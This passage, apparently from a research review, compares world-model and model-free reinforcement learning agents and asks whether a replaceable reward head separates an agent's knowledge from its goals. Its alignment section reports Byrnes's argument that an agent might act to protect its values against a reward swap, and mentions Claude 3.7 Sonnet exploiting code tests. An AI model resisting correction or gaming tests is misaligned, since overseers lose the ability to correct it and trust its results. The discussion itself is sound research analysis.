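The choice of tasks probably matters too. Hamrick's tests included Go and Sokoban, where one bad move can ruin a position many steps later. MR.Q's benchmarks mostly involve moving a body or reacting to a game. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that researchers may need more complex problems to see a reliable benefit from search. They also say MR.Q isn't equipped for tasks that require difficult exploration or memory. DreamerV3 has a recurrent memory, which may explain part of its success in Minecraft and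 DMLab, apart from its ability to predict future states.

### When data and computing power are plentiful

A model-free agent can outperform a world-model agent if it trains on far more data. On DMLab, IMPALA scored 31.0 after 100 million steps, 66.3 after a billion and 85.1 after 10 billion. DreamerV3 scored 71.4 after 100 million steps, which is higher than IMPALA's score after a billion steps but lower than its score after 10 billion. Hafner and colleagues lacked the resources to run DreamerV3 for 10 billion steps, so there is no comparison of the two agents at that length.

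Training for 10 billion steps may be acceptable for a developer with a fast simulator, but it would be impractical on a single physical robot. At 20 steps per second, 100 million steps take about two months and 10 billion take about 16 years.

On Atari, model-free agents don't always catch up as the data increases. With large amounts of data, MuZero still beat the model-free R2D2 on most games. DreamerV3 also led MR.Q after 10 million frames, 25 times as many as Atari 100k allows.

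More computing power also lets developers train larger networks, and prediction losses seem to help agents benefit from them. DreamerV3 improved steadily as Hafner and colleagues increased its size from 12 million to 400 million parameters, and the larger versions needed less experience. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues trained PPO at four network sizes to make a simulated cheetah and a humanoid run. Ordinary PPO gained little or nothing from a larger network. With an added prediction loss, it did better at every size, although it never used the predictions to plan.

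### Training on many tasks at once

Two studies from 2026 compared world-model and model-free agents that learned many tasks together, and reached opposite conclusions. Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared the model-free agent MR.Q with Newt, a world-model agent designed for hundreds of tasks, on the 200 simulated environments of MMBench. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduced EZ-M, a multitask version of EfficientZero, and tested it on a simulated humanoid. Its main model-free baseline was BRC, which relies on a very large critic. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) introduced BRC and tested it on benchmarks with up to 80 tasks and 12 robot bodies.

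| | Newt and MR.Q | EZ-M and BRC |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200, across ten domains | 9 without hand control, 14 with it |
| Environment steps | 10 million | 1 million |
| Network size | Several sizes tested | EZ-M 16 million parameters, BRC 1 billion |
| Computing time | MR.Q improved faster per hour | EZ-M 20 GPU hours, BRC more than 40 |
| Result | MR.Q led during training, but the final scores were similar | EZ-M won overall |

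Both comparisons gave the agents equal numbers of environment steps. Ten million steps spread evenly over 200 tasks is only 50,000 per task, and earlier tests of Newt used 100 million steps. MR.Q kept its lead in longer runs of up to 50 million steps on selected tasks.

Plain TD3, a model-free agent with no prediction losses, matched or beat Newt in all four domains where Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested TD3, so MR.Q's success against Newt isn't entirely due to prediction. MR.Q did better than TD3 in three of the four. Newt may perform poorly with this little data.

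The humanoid tasks suit a shared world model better. Walking and crawling require different actions, but the body and the physics are the same in both. When Liu and colleagues trained EZ-M on one, four or nine tasks, its average score on the same eight tasks rose with the number of tasks it learned together. EZ-M did worse than BRC at a difficult sitting task, possibly because contact between parts of the body is hard to predict.

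EZ-M uses both planning and prediction losses, so its better results don't show whether one or the other was responsible. Nobody has compared EZ-M directly with MR.Q. EZ-M's world model also isn't task-agnostic, because it trains on the rewards, values and policies of all its tasks, and its dynamics network receives a label for the current task. Removing the task labels hurt performance, even though the physics was supposed to be the same across tasks.

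Obando-Ceron and colleagues also tested transfer to 28 new tasks. Before any practice, MR.Q scored 0.13 and Newt scored 0.09 (higher is better). After 200,000 steps of practice on each task, MR.Q scored 0.62 and Newt scored 0.55. So an agent can transfer useful knowledge to new tasks without planning, although both agents needed practice to do them well.

### The cost of several tasks in one environment

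Exploring once and reusing the world model can greatly reduce the total amount of interaction. Suppose an agent explores for 1 million steps without a reward and then practises each task for 150,000 steps, as Plan2Explore did in its few-shot test. The alternative is to train a new agent for 1.15 million steps on each task. For N tasks in the same environment, the totals are

$$1{,}000{,}000 + 150{,}000\,N \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1{,}150{,}000\,N$$

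| Tasks | Explore once | Train separately | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 million | 1.15 million | None |
| 2 | 1.3 million | 2.3 million | 43% |
| 4 | 1.6 million | 4.6 million | 65% |
| 20 | 4 million | 23 million | 83% |

With these budgets, Plan2Explore averaged 92% of the score of a Dreamer agent that had the reward from the start. For a single task, exploring first therefore takes as much interaction and gives a worse result. With four tasks, it saves about two thirds of the interaction but loses about 8% of the score. That loss is an average and may not hold for those four tasks, since Plan2Explore did much worse on some bodies than others.

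This calculation assumes that nothing carries over between environments. If the four tasks involve four different robots, the agent has to explore four times, and the total is 4.6 million steps either way. Some knowledge might carry over between similar robots, but Plan2Explore's results don't measure that.

A better model-free agent might also need fewer than 1.15 million steps per task. If it needed only 500,000, exploring first would take more steps in total for one or two tasks and slightly fewer for three. If it needed 150,000 or fewer, exploring first would never save steps, however many tasks there were. These totals count only environment steps. Each new task also takes computing time, because the agent has to train a new actor and critic in imagination.

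Liu and colleagues make a similar argument in general form. If learning the dynamics takes d_dyn samples and learning one reward takes d_rew, the average cost per task approaches

$$d_{\text{rew}} \quad \text{with a shared model, and} \quad d_{\text{dyn}} + d_{\text{rew}} \quad \text{without one}$$

as the number of tasks grows. With the figures above, that would be 150,000 steps compared with 1.15 million, a ratio of almost eight.

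The result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that model-free agents share nothing useful between tasks, but MR.Q transfers to new tasks and UCBZero shares exploration data across tasks. The second is that a model learned on earlier tasks is good enough for every later one, so the agent only has to learn the new reward. In Craftax, where exploration rarely reached the later stages of the game, the agent still needed a lot of practice after it received its reward.

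## How do large pretrained systems divide world knowledge from objective?

Some large pretrained systems keep world knowledge and objective in separate modules, so an engineer can replace the objective without changing the part that predicts what happens next. Others separate them by training stage, with one network that learns first to predict and then to pursue an objective. The later stage changes the weights that hold the earlier knowledge, and it doesn't produce a separate reward component that an engineer could detach.

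A corridor agent with a transition table and a reward head keeps its world knowledge and its objective in separate modules. Suppose instead that a single network learned the corridor's layout and was then trained on task A until it reliably turned right in cell 3. The same weights would hold both its knowledge of where "left" leads and its habit of turning right. An engineer who wanted it to do task B could train it further or start again from a copy saved before task A.

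Robot planners that work toward a goal image keep world knowledge and the objective in separate modules, while language-model agents usually separate them only by training stage. Dreamer 4 combines the two approaches.

### Dreamer 4's three phases

Hafner and colleagues designed Dreamer 4 to learn Minecraft from recordings, without playing the game during training. The recordings are 2,541 hours of people playing, with their mouse and keyboard actions. The model has 2 billion parameters, of which 400 million are in a tokenizer that compresses video frames into latent states. The other 1.6 billion are in a transformer that predicts the next latent state. Training has three phases:

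1. **Pretraining.** The tokenizer learns to rebuild video frames from partly hidden ones. The transformer then learns to predict latent states from earlier latent states and actions. There are no tasks or rewards yet.
2. **Finetuning.** The transformer receives a task label as an extra input, and gains a reward head and a policy head, which is the actor. The reward head learns to predict success at 20 tasks, using events logged in the recordings. The policy head learns to imitate the players. Prediction training continues alongside.
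3. **Imagination training.** Hafner and colleagues freeze the transformer and add a value head, which is the critic. The policy and value heads then learn from trajectories that the transformer generates and the reward head scores.

DreamerV3 trains its world model, reward head and actor together, so the data it collects changes as the actor improves. Dreamer 4 learns from fixed recordings, so its actor doesn't affect the world model's training data. The recordings reflect what the players wanted to do, so they probably cover the game much better than random actions would, but not evenly.

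Two details of the third phase would affect a reward swap. The policy learns only from whether an imagined outcome was better or worse than the value head predicted, not from the size of the difference, so a new reward on a different scale should cause no trouble. Training also penalizes the policy for departing from the behavior it learned by imitating the players. This penalty keeps the policy in situations the world model has learned, but it would hinder the policy if a new reward required something the players never did.

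### What the task label can reach

In a transformer, each element of the input sequence can take in information from the others, and the designer can block particular connections. Dreamer 4 receives the task label through special elements called agent tokens, which take in information from the images and actions but send none back. The policy and reward heads take their input from the agent tokens, so their outputs can depend on the task, while the predicted video depends only on what has happened and what the agent does.

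If the world model received the task label as input, it could learn to predict success from the label instead of from the actor's actions. For example, if nearly every corridor recording labelled "go to red" ended in the red room, the model might predict the red room even when the actor walked right, away from it. Imagination training would then reward the actor for walking in either direction. Hafner and colleagues call this causal confusion.

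During finetuning, half of the sequences show a player completing a task, and the other half are a uniform sample. The policy imitates only the successful half, and the transformer learns to predict only from the uniform half. Training the transformer on the successful half as well could make it overestimate how often attempts succeed.

One-way attention stops the task label from influencing the world model's predictions, but during finetuning, gradients from the reward and policy heads still pass through the agent tokens and update the transformer's weights. By the architecture test, Dreamer 4 is therefore task-agnostic after pretraining but not strictly so after finetuning. The practical effect may be small, as it was in Hansen and Wang's test of a similar, smaller model.

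### Results in Minecraft

Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 60-minute games of Minecraft, each starting in a random world with no items. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of games and found a diamond in 0.7%, becoming the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning only from recordings. The strongest alternative, which made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games, was a policy based on Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model that they finetuned to imitate the players in those recordings. Gemma 3's pretraining had used far more data and computing power than Dreamer 4's training.

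Imagination training accounts for only part of this lead. A policy that only imitated the players did better when it started from Dreamer 4's world model than when it started from Gemma 3, apparently because learning to predict video had produced a better basis for acting in the game. Imagination training then helped most with the hardest items.

A person also tested the world model without an agent by trying to complete 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside the video it generated. The person completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier Minecraft model. However, inventory items sometimes became unclear or changed, which would cause errors in a reward that depended on exactly what the player was carrying.

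During each game, Dreamer 4 follows a fixed sequence of task labels from one milestone to the next, so its objective changes many times. This is multitask training rather than a reward swap, because all 20 tasks were part of finetuning. Each label is only a position in a list, so the network could not use a 21st label without being trained on it. Hafner and colleagues note that text descriptions could replace the list.

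A real test would be to keep the pretrained transformer frozen while relabeling and retraining for a task not used in finetuning. The design seems well suited to this, but the published experiments don't include it.

### How much of the knowledge needs actions?

Most video doesn't include a record of the actions taken. To test how much this matters, Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's world model on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the actions for only some of those hours. They measured how closely its predictions matched the real video, on a scale where a model trained with no actions scores 0% and one trained with all of them scores 100%.

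| Training data with actions | Score on PSNR (pixel accuracy) | Score on SSIM (similarity of structure) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |
| Only the game's main world, tested in its two other worlds | 76% | 80% |

Given the actions for about 4% of the video, the model learned most of what it would have learned from the actions for all of it. In the last row, the model had watched video of the two other worlds, which look very different, but without the matching actions. It still predicted fairly well what actions would do in those worlds.

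The model seems to learn how the world behaves mainly from watching video, and it seems to need only a little extra data to connect this knowledge to keyboard and mouse actions. If the same holds for ordinary web video, developers could train world models on huge amounts of data that no agent collected in pursuit of a reward. However, the experiment covered only one game, and it measured prediction without training any agents in the resulting models.

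### Planning toward a goal image

Some robot planners have no reward head. Their designers take a large network pretrained to turn images or video into latent states, and train a second network to predict how a robot's actions change those states. The planner receives its objective only when the robot has to act, usually as a picture of the desired result. DINO-WM (*World models on pre-trained visual features enable zero-shot planning*) is an early example. *JEPA Dots* (2026), which cites DINO-WM, applies latent world models to robots that follow language instructions.

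In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the planner V-JEPA 2-AC controlled robot arms in two laboratories. Its average success rates on seven tests ranged from 25% to 100%. To pick up an object and put it somewhere else, it needed three pictures: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. It switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. The person who chose the pictures had therefore already done part of the planning.

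Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, introduced a successor that needs only a picture of the final result. They trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, and kept the network that encodes the images frozen. The planner looks for the actions whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal:

$$a^\star = \arg\min_{a_1, \dots, a_H} \left\lVert \hat{z}_H(a_1, \dots, a_H) - z_g \right\rVert_1$$

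ẑ_H is the latent state that the model predicts after H actions, and z_g is the latent state of the goal picture. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. If z_g is (1, 0) and two plans lead to (0.9, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.1), their distances are 0.3 and 0.7, so the planner ranks the first plan higher.

The objective is just z_g and the rule for measuring distance. A corridor planner would go left if given a picture of the red room and right if given a picture of the blue one, with no training in between. Task A, which rewards reaching either room, needs two pictures and a rule that uses the smaller distance. Many objectives are awkward to express this way. A picture of a cup on a shelf shows where the cup should end up, but not that the robot should avoid knocking over a vase on the way. It also includes details that may not matter, such as the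 position of the arm.

RoboJEPA's loss and architecture contain no reward, so its model is task-agnostic by those two tests, but its data comes mostly from people or programs carrying out tasks with robots. The frozen image encoder also limits which goals the planner can tell apart. Zholus and colleagues found that their predictors improved steadily with size with V-JEPA 2.1 as the encoder, but not with the original V-JEPA 2.

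Better prediction improved planning in simple reaching tasks, but when an obstacle blocked the direct path, smaller models often beat larger ones. The models had been trained to predict only two steps ahead, and going around an obstacle requires predicting further. After Zholus and colleagues extended this to ten steps in the final part of training, the larger models did better. Pushing an object to a target was harder, and no model trained with less than about 10²² operations succeeded. These results fit the earlier evidence that average accuracy is a poor guide to planning unless it measures the kind of prediction the planner needs.

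A planner can also learn its latent states from scratch. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the encoder together with the predictor and added two losses in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*. The first trains the model to infer which action links two latent states, and the second ties the latent states to the robot's physical position and motion. The planner succeeded in 98% of attempts at a block-pushing task and 87% of attempts at moving a cube. Neither loss uses a reward, so both help preserve information for control without favoring a particular goal.

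### Generated worlds as training grounds

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates an interactive video world from a text description or a starting image, and an agent can practise inside it. Yang (2026) argues in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that agents should do most of their learning in such models when real actions are slow, expensive or risky. Yang defines a world model as having separate components for dynamics, rewards and the range of tasks. In robotics, researchers often pair a video model, which predicts what an action would look like, with a vision-language model that rates the resulting video.

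Pairing a video model with a rating model separates world knowledge from the objective by module, on a large scale. An engineer can change the objective by asking the rating model a different question. But the rating model judges only what the video shows. If the video model wrongly shows a gripper holding a cup that it would really have dropped, the agent is rewarded for actions that would drop the cup.

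*SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that learns this way, a version of Google's Gemini model that plays 3D games with a keyboard and mouse. It first learns mainly from recordings of people playing, mixed with some of Gemini's original training data to preserve its ability to reason and hold conversations. The agent can then improve by itself while one model sets tasks, another scores its attempts, and Genie 3 or an ordinary game supplies the world. According to Google DeepMind (2025), this experience can help train the next version of the agent.

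As a training system, SIMA 2 with Genie 3 separates world knowledge from objective by module. The world, the task setter, the scorer and the agent are four separate models, so developers can change the objective without retraining Genie. But the agent also has its own knowledge of how worlds behave, acquired in Gemini's pretraining and from the recordings. That knowledge shares weights with the agent's policy, so within the agent the two are separated only by training stage.

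Dreamer 4's policy head is more closely integrated with its world model than SIMA 2 is with Genie, because it takes the world model's internal state as input, while SIMA 2 receives only the images Genie produces. A looser connection makes either part easier to replace, but the agent has to interpret every image itself.

The limits of a generated world also restrict which rewards an agent can practise for. Hafner and colleagues note that Genie 3 offers only camera movements and a single general-purpose "interact" button, and that such models still struggle with the exact physics of handling objects. An agent could be rewarded for finding a door in such a world, but the world would be less useful for teaching it to build a lock. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a successor with better physics, sound and more natural human motion.

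### Language models that learn to predict, then to succeed

A language model's pretraining teaches it to predict text, much of which describes the results of actions. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to produce outputs that score well. The score may come from a reward model, which is a separate network, or from a checker, such as a program that runs the model's code. The scorer isn't needed after training, so developers usually deploy only the original network with its changed weights.

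*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) adds a training stage, RWML, in which the language model learns to predict the consequences of its own actions before it receives any reward for completing tasks.

The model first attempts each training task several times, which produces a record of situations, actions and results. For each step, it then reasons about what the action will do and writes a prediction. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, the action might be "go to sidetable 1" and the result a list of the objects on the table. An embedding model, E, turns the prediction ŝ and the real result s into lists of numbers, and the prediction earns a reward if the two are close enough:

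$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 - \cos(E(\hat{s}), E(s)) < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold τ sets how close a prediction must be to the real result to earn the reward, and the two can differ in wording. Although this stage uses reinforcement learning, its reward depends on the prediction's accuracy, not on the task. The next stage trains the same weights again with a reward for completing the task.

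The table shows success rates for a 7-billion-parameter agent on ALFWorld and an 8-billion-parameter agent on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Copying the exact text of results | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| RWML | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Task reward | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Copying results, then task reward | 80.4% | 40.3% |
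| RWML, then task reward | 87.9% | 43.7% |
| Best method using experts or stronger models | 83.3% | 45.0% |

Learning to predict made the agents better at their tasks even without a task reward, but on ALFWorld the task reward had a much larger effect. Combining the two gave the best results of any method that didn't rely on experts or stronger models. Extra data alone doesn't explain the gain on ALFWorld, because copying results used the same data and didn't help there.

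The second row shows a risk of keeping everything in one set of weights. Training the model to copy results was meant to improve its knowledge of the environment, but it also damaged the model's ability to act, cutting its success on ALFWorld from 13.0% to 2.8%. In an agent with separate modules, an engineer can train the predictor without directly changing the policy's weights.

The loss in RWML's prediction stage is task-agnostic because it uses no task reward, but the data is not, since it comes from attempts at the benchmark's own tasks. The gains may not all come from accurate knowledge, given the earlier finding that agents can benefit from prediction training even with mismatched results.

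An engineer could give such an agent a new reward by saving a copy of the model after the prediction stage and repeating the final stage from there. This would reuse what the model had learned about the environment, but it would require running reinforcement learning on the whole network again. The engineer could also start from the finished agent, but its initial behavior would be suited to the old reward. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* doesn't test either option.

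Users can also change a language model's task by changing its instructions. But an ordinary language model processes those instructions together with the rest of its input, so, unlike in Dreamer 4, nothing in its design prevents the requested task from influencing its predictions of what will happen.

### Writing a policy from source code

A simulated environment's source code can fully describe both its dynamics and its reward. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave this code to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6 Astra. The agent read the code, wrote a program to act in the environment, tested it, and revised it. This process used no reinforcement learning, and the finished program ran without the language model.

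These programs beat model-free agents on 15 of 16 tasks, usually with far less practice. In DoorKey, which requires finding a key and opening a door, the coding agent needed 1,789 steps to reach an 80% success rate, while DreamerV3 needed 400,000. Precise movement was harder for the programs, and DreamerV3 did better on both versions of a two-legged walking task. On a set of simulated locomotion tasks with recorded data, the programs averaged 59.9, compared with 80.6 for the best learning method.

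In principle, this is an especially clean form of separation by module. To switch the corridor from task A to task B, an engineer would change the blue room's reward from 1 to −1 in the code, and the coding agent would write a new policy. Unlike a latent state, the code can't lose the distinction between the rooms. But because the code is the environment's own, the method doesn't learn a world model and works only where such code exists.

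The experiments suggest that the code was often not the main source of the agent's knowledge. When Zhang and colleagues withheld it and supplied only task descriptions and feedback, scores fell on eight tasks, rose on three and stayed the same on five. Most of the differences were small. GPT-6 Astra had already learned a lot about games and control in pretraining, and could learn more by testing its programs. The code mattered most when good examples were scarce. In one simulated kitchen with few successful recordings, it raised the score from 40.9 to 96.2.

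Zhang and colleagues changed parts of the tasks other than the goal. When they altered how much of the grid the agent could see in four navigation tasks, the old programs succeeded in at most 11% of attempts. The coding agent then reread the code and revised each program once, without any practice, and the revised programs succeeded in at least 98%. The same approach failed completely when a combat task grew from 8 soldiers against 9 to 27 against 30.

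The finished programs are readable, but they don't separate dynamics from objective. One combat program makes certain units retreat when an enemy comes within 2.8 map units. That number depends on both how the game works and the aim of winning, and no line contains only the aim. For a new objective, the coding agent would have to go back to the environment's code or work out which rules still applied.

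### Which division do current robots use?

Current robotics research uses both kinds of separation. Many robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a pretrained vision-language model and finetune it on demonstrations, so knowledge and behavior share weights, and there may be no reward at any stage. Planners such as RoboJEPA keep their predictions separate from the goal.

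Zholus and colleagues tested both kinds on a real robot arm. The table shows success rates.

| System | Form of the goal | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |

The two vision-language-action models, π0-FAST and π0.5, did best on the most complicated task and poorly on the simpler ones. Zholus and colleagues suspect this is because the models' demonstrations consist mostly of picking things up and placing them, and seldom include words such as "lift". RoboJEPA doesn't depend on such words, so it can pursue a goal that few demonstrations were meant to achieve.

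This is some evidence that a separate objective is flexible, but the comparison is uneven because a picture of the final scene gives the planner much more detail than a short instruction. Someone also had to move the robot and place the object by hand to take that picture. Planning takes several seconds at a time for the largest model, even on multiple GPUs.

Some designs fall between the two. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) describes a robot model that receives its task through generated pictures, which makes it better at following instructions when the scene or wording changes. The pictures resemble RoboJEPA's goals, but they are input to a model that also produces the actions. Hafner and colleagues have also trained Dreamer 4's world model on robot video. People could steer the imagined robot to pick up objects or flip a bowl, but the researchers didn't train a robot policy in the world model.

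### Classifying the systems

A practical way to classify a system is by what remains after an engineer removes its objective. Removing RoboJEPA's objective leaves the whole predictor, but the only clean way to remove a language-model agent's objective is to go back to a copy from before the reward training.

| System | Where its predictive knowledge is | Where its objective is | Type of separation |
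|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA | A separate predictor | A goal picture | Module |
| Dreamer 4 | A transformer, frozen in the last phase | A task label and reward head | Both |
| SIMA 2 with Genie 3 | Genie 3 and the agent's own weights | A task setter and a scorer in training, instructions in use | Module in the training system, stage in the agent |
| Language model with RWML | The same weights as its policy | A task reward in training, instructions in use | Stage |
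| π0.5 and π0-FAST | The same weights as their policies | Written instructions | Stage, with imitation in place of reward |
| Policy written from source code | The environment's code and the coding agent's weights | The reward function in the code | Module in the code, none in the finished policy |

A small change in training can move a system from one category toward another. Hafner and colleagues found that Dreamer 4 performed slightly better when the transformer kept learning during imagination training, though this took more computation. In that version, training for reward directly changes the world model's weights. To stop the network from losing its other abilities, they had to keep training it to predict video, imitate the players and predict rewards at the same time.

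## Does a replaceable reward head separate what an agent knows from what it wants?

A replaceable reward head separates what an agent knows from what it wants in some agents, but not all. If an agent makes a new plan at every step, replacing the reward head changes its goals immediately. If it acts through a trained actor, it keeps pursuing the old objective until someone retrains the actor. Even in a planner, it is hard to build a reward head that captures what people care about, and a thorough search for high-scoring plans tends to find plans that the head scores too highly.

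"Wants" is shorthand here for whatever makes an agent choose actions that lead to some outcomes and not others. It implies nothing about feelings.

### One world model, opposite rewards

A world model doesn't rank the results it predicts, so the same model can work with a reward function and its opposite. In the corridor, the best move under task B is to the left in every cell. If an engineer reverses the signs of both rewards, the best move is to the right in every cell. The transition table stays the same, so nobody could work out from it which task the agent had.

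Larger systems can also use one model for opposite goals. Plan2Explore's model worked for running both forward and backward, and Sobal and colleagues made their planner move away from a target by reversing the sign of its score.

These examples show that knowing an environment well doesn't determine what an agent will try to do in it. Philosophers call a broader version of this claim the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Both claims are about what is possible, so a single working example is strong evidence for them.

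The examples don't show that every capable agent has this structure. A language model trained for reward may have no separate part whose sign an engineer could reverse. Some world models also can't serve every reward. For example, a model that merges the red and blue rooms can serve task A and its opposite, but not task B. Knowledge doesn't determine what an agent wants, but an agent learns most about the places it chooses to go, so its aims affect what it knows.

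### Where an objective leaves its mark

Training for a reward can affect at least six things, and a new reward head replaces only the first.

| Place | How the old objective gets there | Effect after a new reward head |
|---|---|---|
| Reward head | It learns from reward labels | None, because the engineer has replaced it |
| Critic | It learns to predict returns under the old reward | It still ranks situations by the old reward |
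| Actor | It learns actions that raised the old return | It still takes those actions |
| Behavioral prior | The agent imitates people or earlier policies that had aims of their own | It pulls a new actor back toward their behavior |
| Latent state | Reward and value errors affect which details it keeps | It may lack details that the new reward depends on |
| Data | The old policy chose where to go | The model is less accurate elsewhere |

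The actor and critic encode what the agent wants, in the sense used here, because they directly favor some outcomes. A behavioral prior does too, but more weakly. The latent state and the data don't favor any outcome, but they limit which new objectives the agent can pursue well. Blocking one way that reward influences the world model may leave others open. For example, Dreamer 4's one-way attention doesn't stop reward errors from changing the world model's weights.

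### Replacing the head without retraining the actor

Suppose three corridor agents have learned task A. An engineer replaces each agent's reward head A with reward head B and changes nothing else. All three agents start in cell 3 and use a discount factor of 0.9.

| How the agent chooses | What it does | Return under task B |
|---|---|---|
| Actor trained on task A | Walks right into the blue room | −0.9 |
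| Search one move ahead, then the critic from task A | Moves between cells 3 and 4 forever | 0 |
| Search three moves ahead, with no critic | Walks left into the red room | 0.81 |

The first agent's reward head correctly predicts −1 for the blue room, but the actor doesn't use it when choosing actions. An engineer could delete the reward head from a trained Dreamer agent without changing its actions. The head is needed for training, but by the time the agent is in use, the agent's objective is in the actor.

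The second agent combines the old critic with the new reward head. In cell 3, the critic gives cell 4 a value of 1 and cell 2 a value of 0.9, so the agent moves right. In cell 4, the reward head predicts −1 for the next step right, so the agent turns back. It never enters a room, although each task rewards it for entering one of them. A partial swap can therefore produce behavior that suits neither objective.

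Only the third agent takes its aims entirely from the new head. People seem to use both methods, according to AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes. In the discussion of *My AGI Threat Model* (Byrnes, 2021), he gives the example of someone who puts on shoes because they picture themselves eating candy from the store. After many trips, putting on shoes can become a habit, something they do without picturing the candy.

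### Byrnes: the value function holds the wants

The corridor agents stop learning once they are in use, but Byrnes considers a future agent whose world model, planner and value function all keep learning. The planner uses the world model to predict what a plan would lead to and the value function to judge whether that is desirable. A reward calculator, written by programmers, only sends signals that gradually adjust the value function, so if programmers replaced the calculator, the agent would at first want the same things as before.

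Byrnes argues that the value function probably won't match the reward, for several reasons:

- Many value functions fit the same history of rewards. Punishing an agent whenever someone catches it lying could teach it that lying is bad or that getting caught is bad.
- The learning algorithm has to guess what caused each reward, and it can guess wrong.
- The value function judges concepts in the world model, and those concepts change as the agent learns.
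- An agent that understands its own learning may act to protect its current values. People do something similar when they put their phone across the room to avoid being tempted by it later.

The last reason bears directly on reward swaps, because such an agent could have a motive to prevent one.

Byrnes first argued for this conclusion by noting that the two functions take different inputs. The reward calculator's only input might be whether someone is pressing a button, while the value function can assign a value to an idea such as the universe being infinite. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, objected that nobody wants the value function to equal the reward. If the reward is for being high up, the top of a slide has a high reward but a low value, because the agent will soon be at the bottom. Demski's test was whether the value function correctly predicts future reward. Byrnes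 agreed and said the value function should be compared with the expected sum of rewards.

The correction weakens the argument from different inputs but not the argument from ambiguity. If a corridor agent has only ever entered the blue room, "rooms are good" and "the blue room is good" fit all its rewards equally well, but only the first implies that the red room is good. Demski also doubted that the agent would need to keep adjusting its weights while in use. If it didn't need to, its values would be less likely to drift, though they could still be wrong from the start.

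### Turner: reward trains the agent without becoming its goal

Alex Turner makes a related argument about actors in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). It concerns policy-gradient methods, which in their simplest form change the policy's weights θ by

$$\Delta\theta \propto R\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

R is the return that followed action a in state s. The reward affects how much training strengthens an action, but the policy π can act without representing reward.

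Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot's network led to that action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Turner therefore expects the robot to end up pursuing something like clean floors rather than button presses. Turner would call it a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chose the reward over doing the task when it could have only one.

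Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people mostly pursue other things.

The essay's argument is harder to apply to planners such as PlaNet, for which predicted reward is the optimization target by design. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) cites the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. Excluding all model-based methods may be too strict, because Dreamer is model-based but its actor loss has much the same form as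 the formula above. The essay's argument should therefore apply to Dreamer's trained actor as well.

Language models complicate the argument because they have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. Turner noted in 2022 that this might matter but did not analyze it. Olli Järviniemi, who later reviewed Turner's essay, considers some forms of reward-seeking very likely and points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which exploited the tests meant to check its code. Turner has since replied that finding an unintended way to pass a test is different from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. Observers often can't tell from behavior alone which of these an agent is doing.

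### Why knowing about welfare isn't enough

Because a planner of this kind takes its aims from the reward head, an engineer might try to give it good aims by attaching a head that rewards human welfare. Even if the world model already represents welfare, that representation may be unlabeled, and the engineer would still have to find it and distinguish it from everything that usually accompanies welfare.

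Learning the head from human judgments doesn't solve this. In John Wentworth's example from *The Pointers Problem* (2020), an AI system shows a person pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a genocide that few of the pictures show, so the person ranks it about as high as a world without one. The system may learn that genocide is acceptable as long as it stays out of the news. A head that predicted every ranking perfectly would have learned what looks good to the person, and the world model represents that as a different variable from what is good.

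Wentworth argues that this difficulty runs deep:

1. People care about things they infer, such as whether a stranger is happy, and not about the light reaching their eyes.
2. They care whether the stranger really is happy, not just whether they believe it.
3. "Happy" is a variable in the person's own model of the world, and a different model may have no matching variable. Someone could even care about the happiness of ghosts.

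An AI system must therefore match variables in a person's model to variables in its own before it can learn what the person values. Watching behavior reveals only some of those values, because people also care about strangers their choices never affect. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) discusses this as the underdetermination problem in learning values.

Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of *The Pointers Problem*, called the question important but not very new, and said the essay overlooks the fact that people learn. A person doesn't have one fixed model, and can consider many hypotheses about the world while caring about the same things. Kosoy proposes defining reward on a basic set of states that every hypothesis must be able to translate into. If ι is the translation, the reward for a state s in a detailed model is

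$$r_{\text{detailed}}(s) = r(\iota(s))$$

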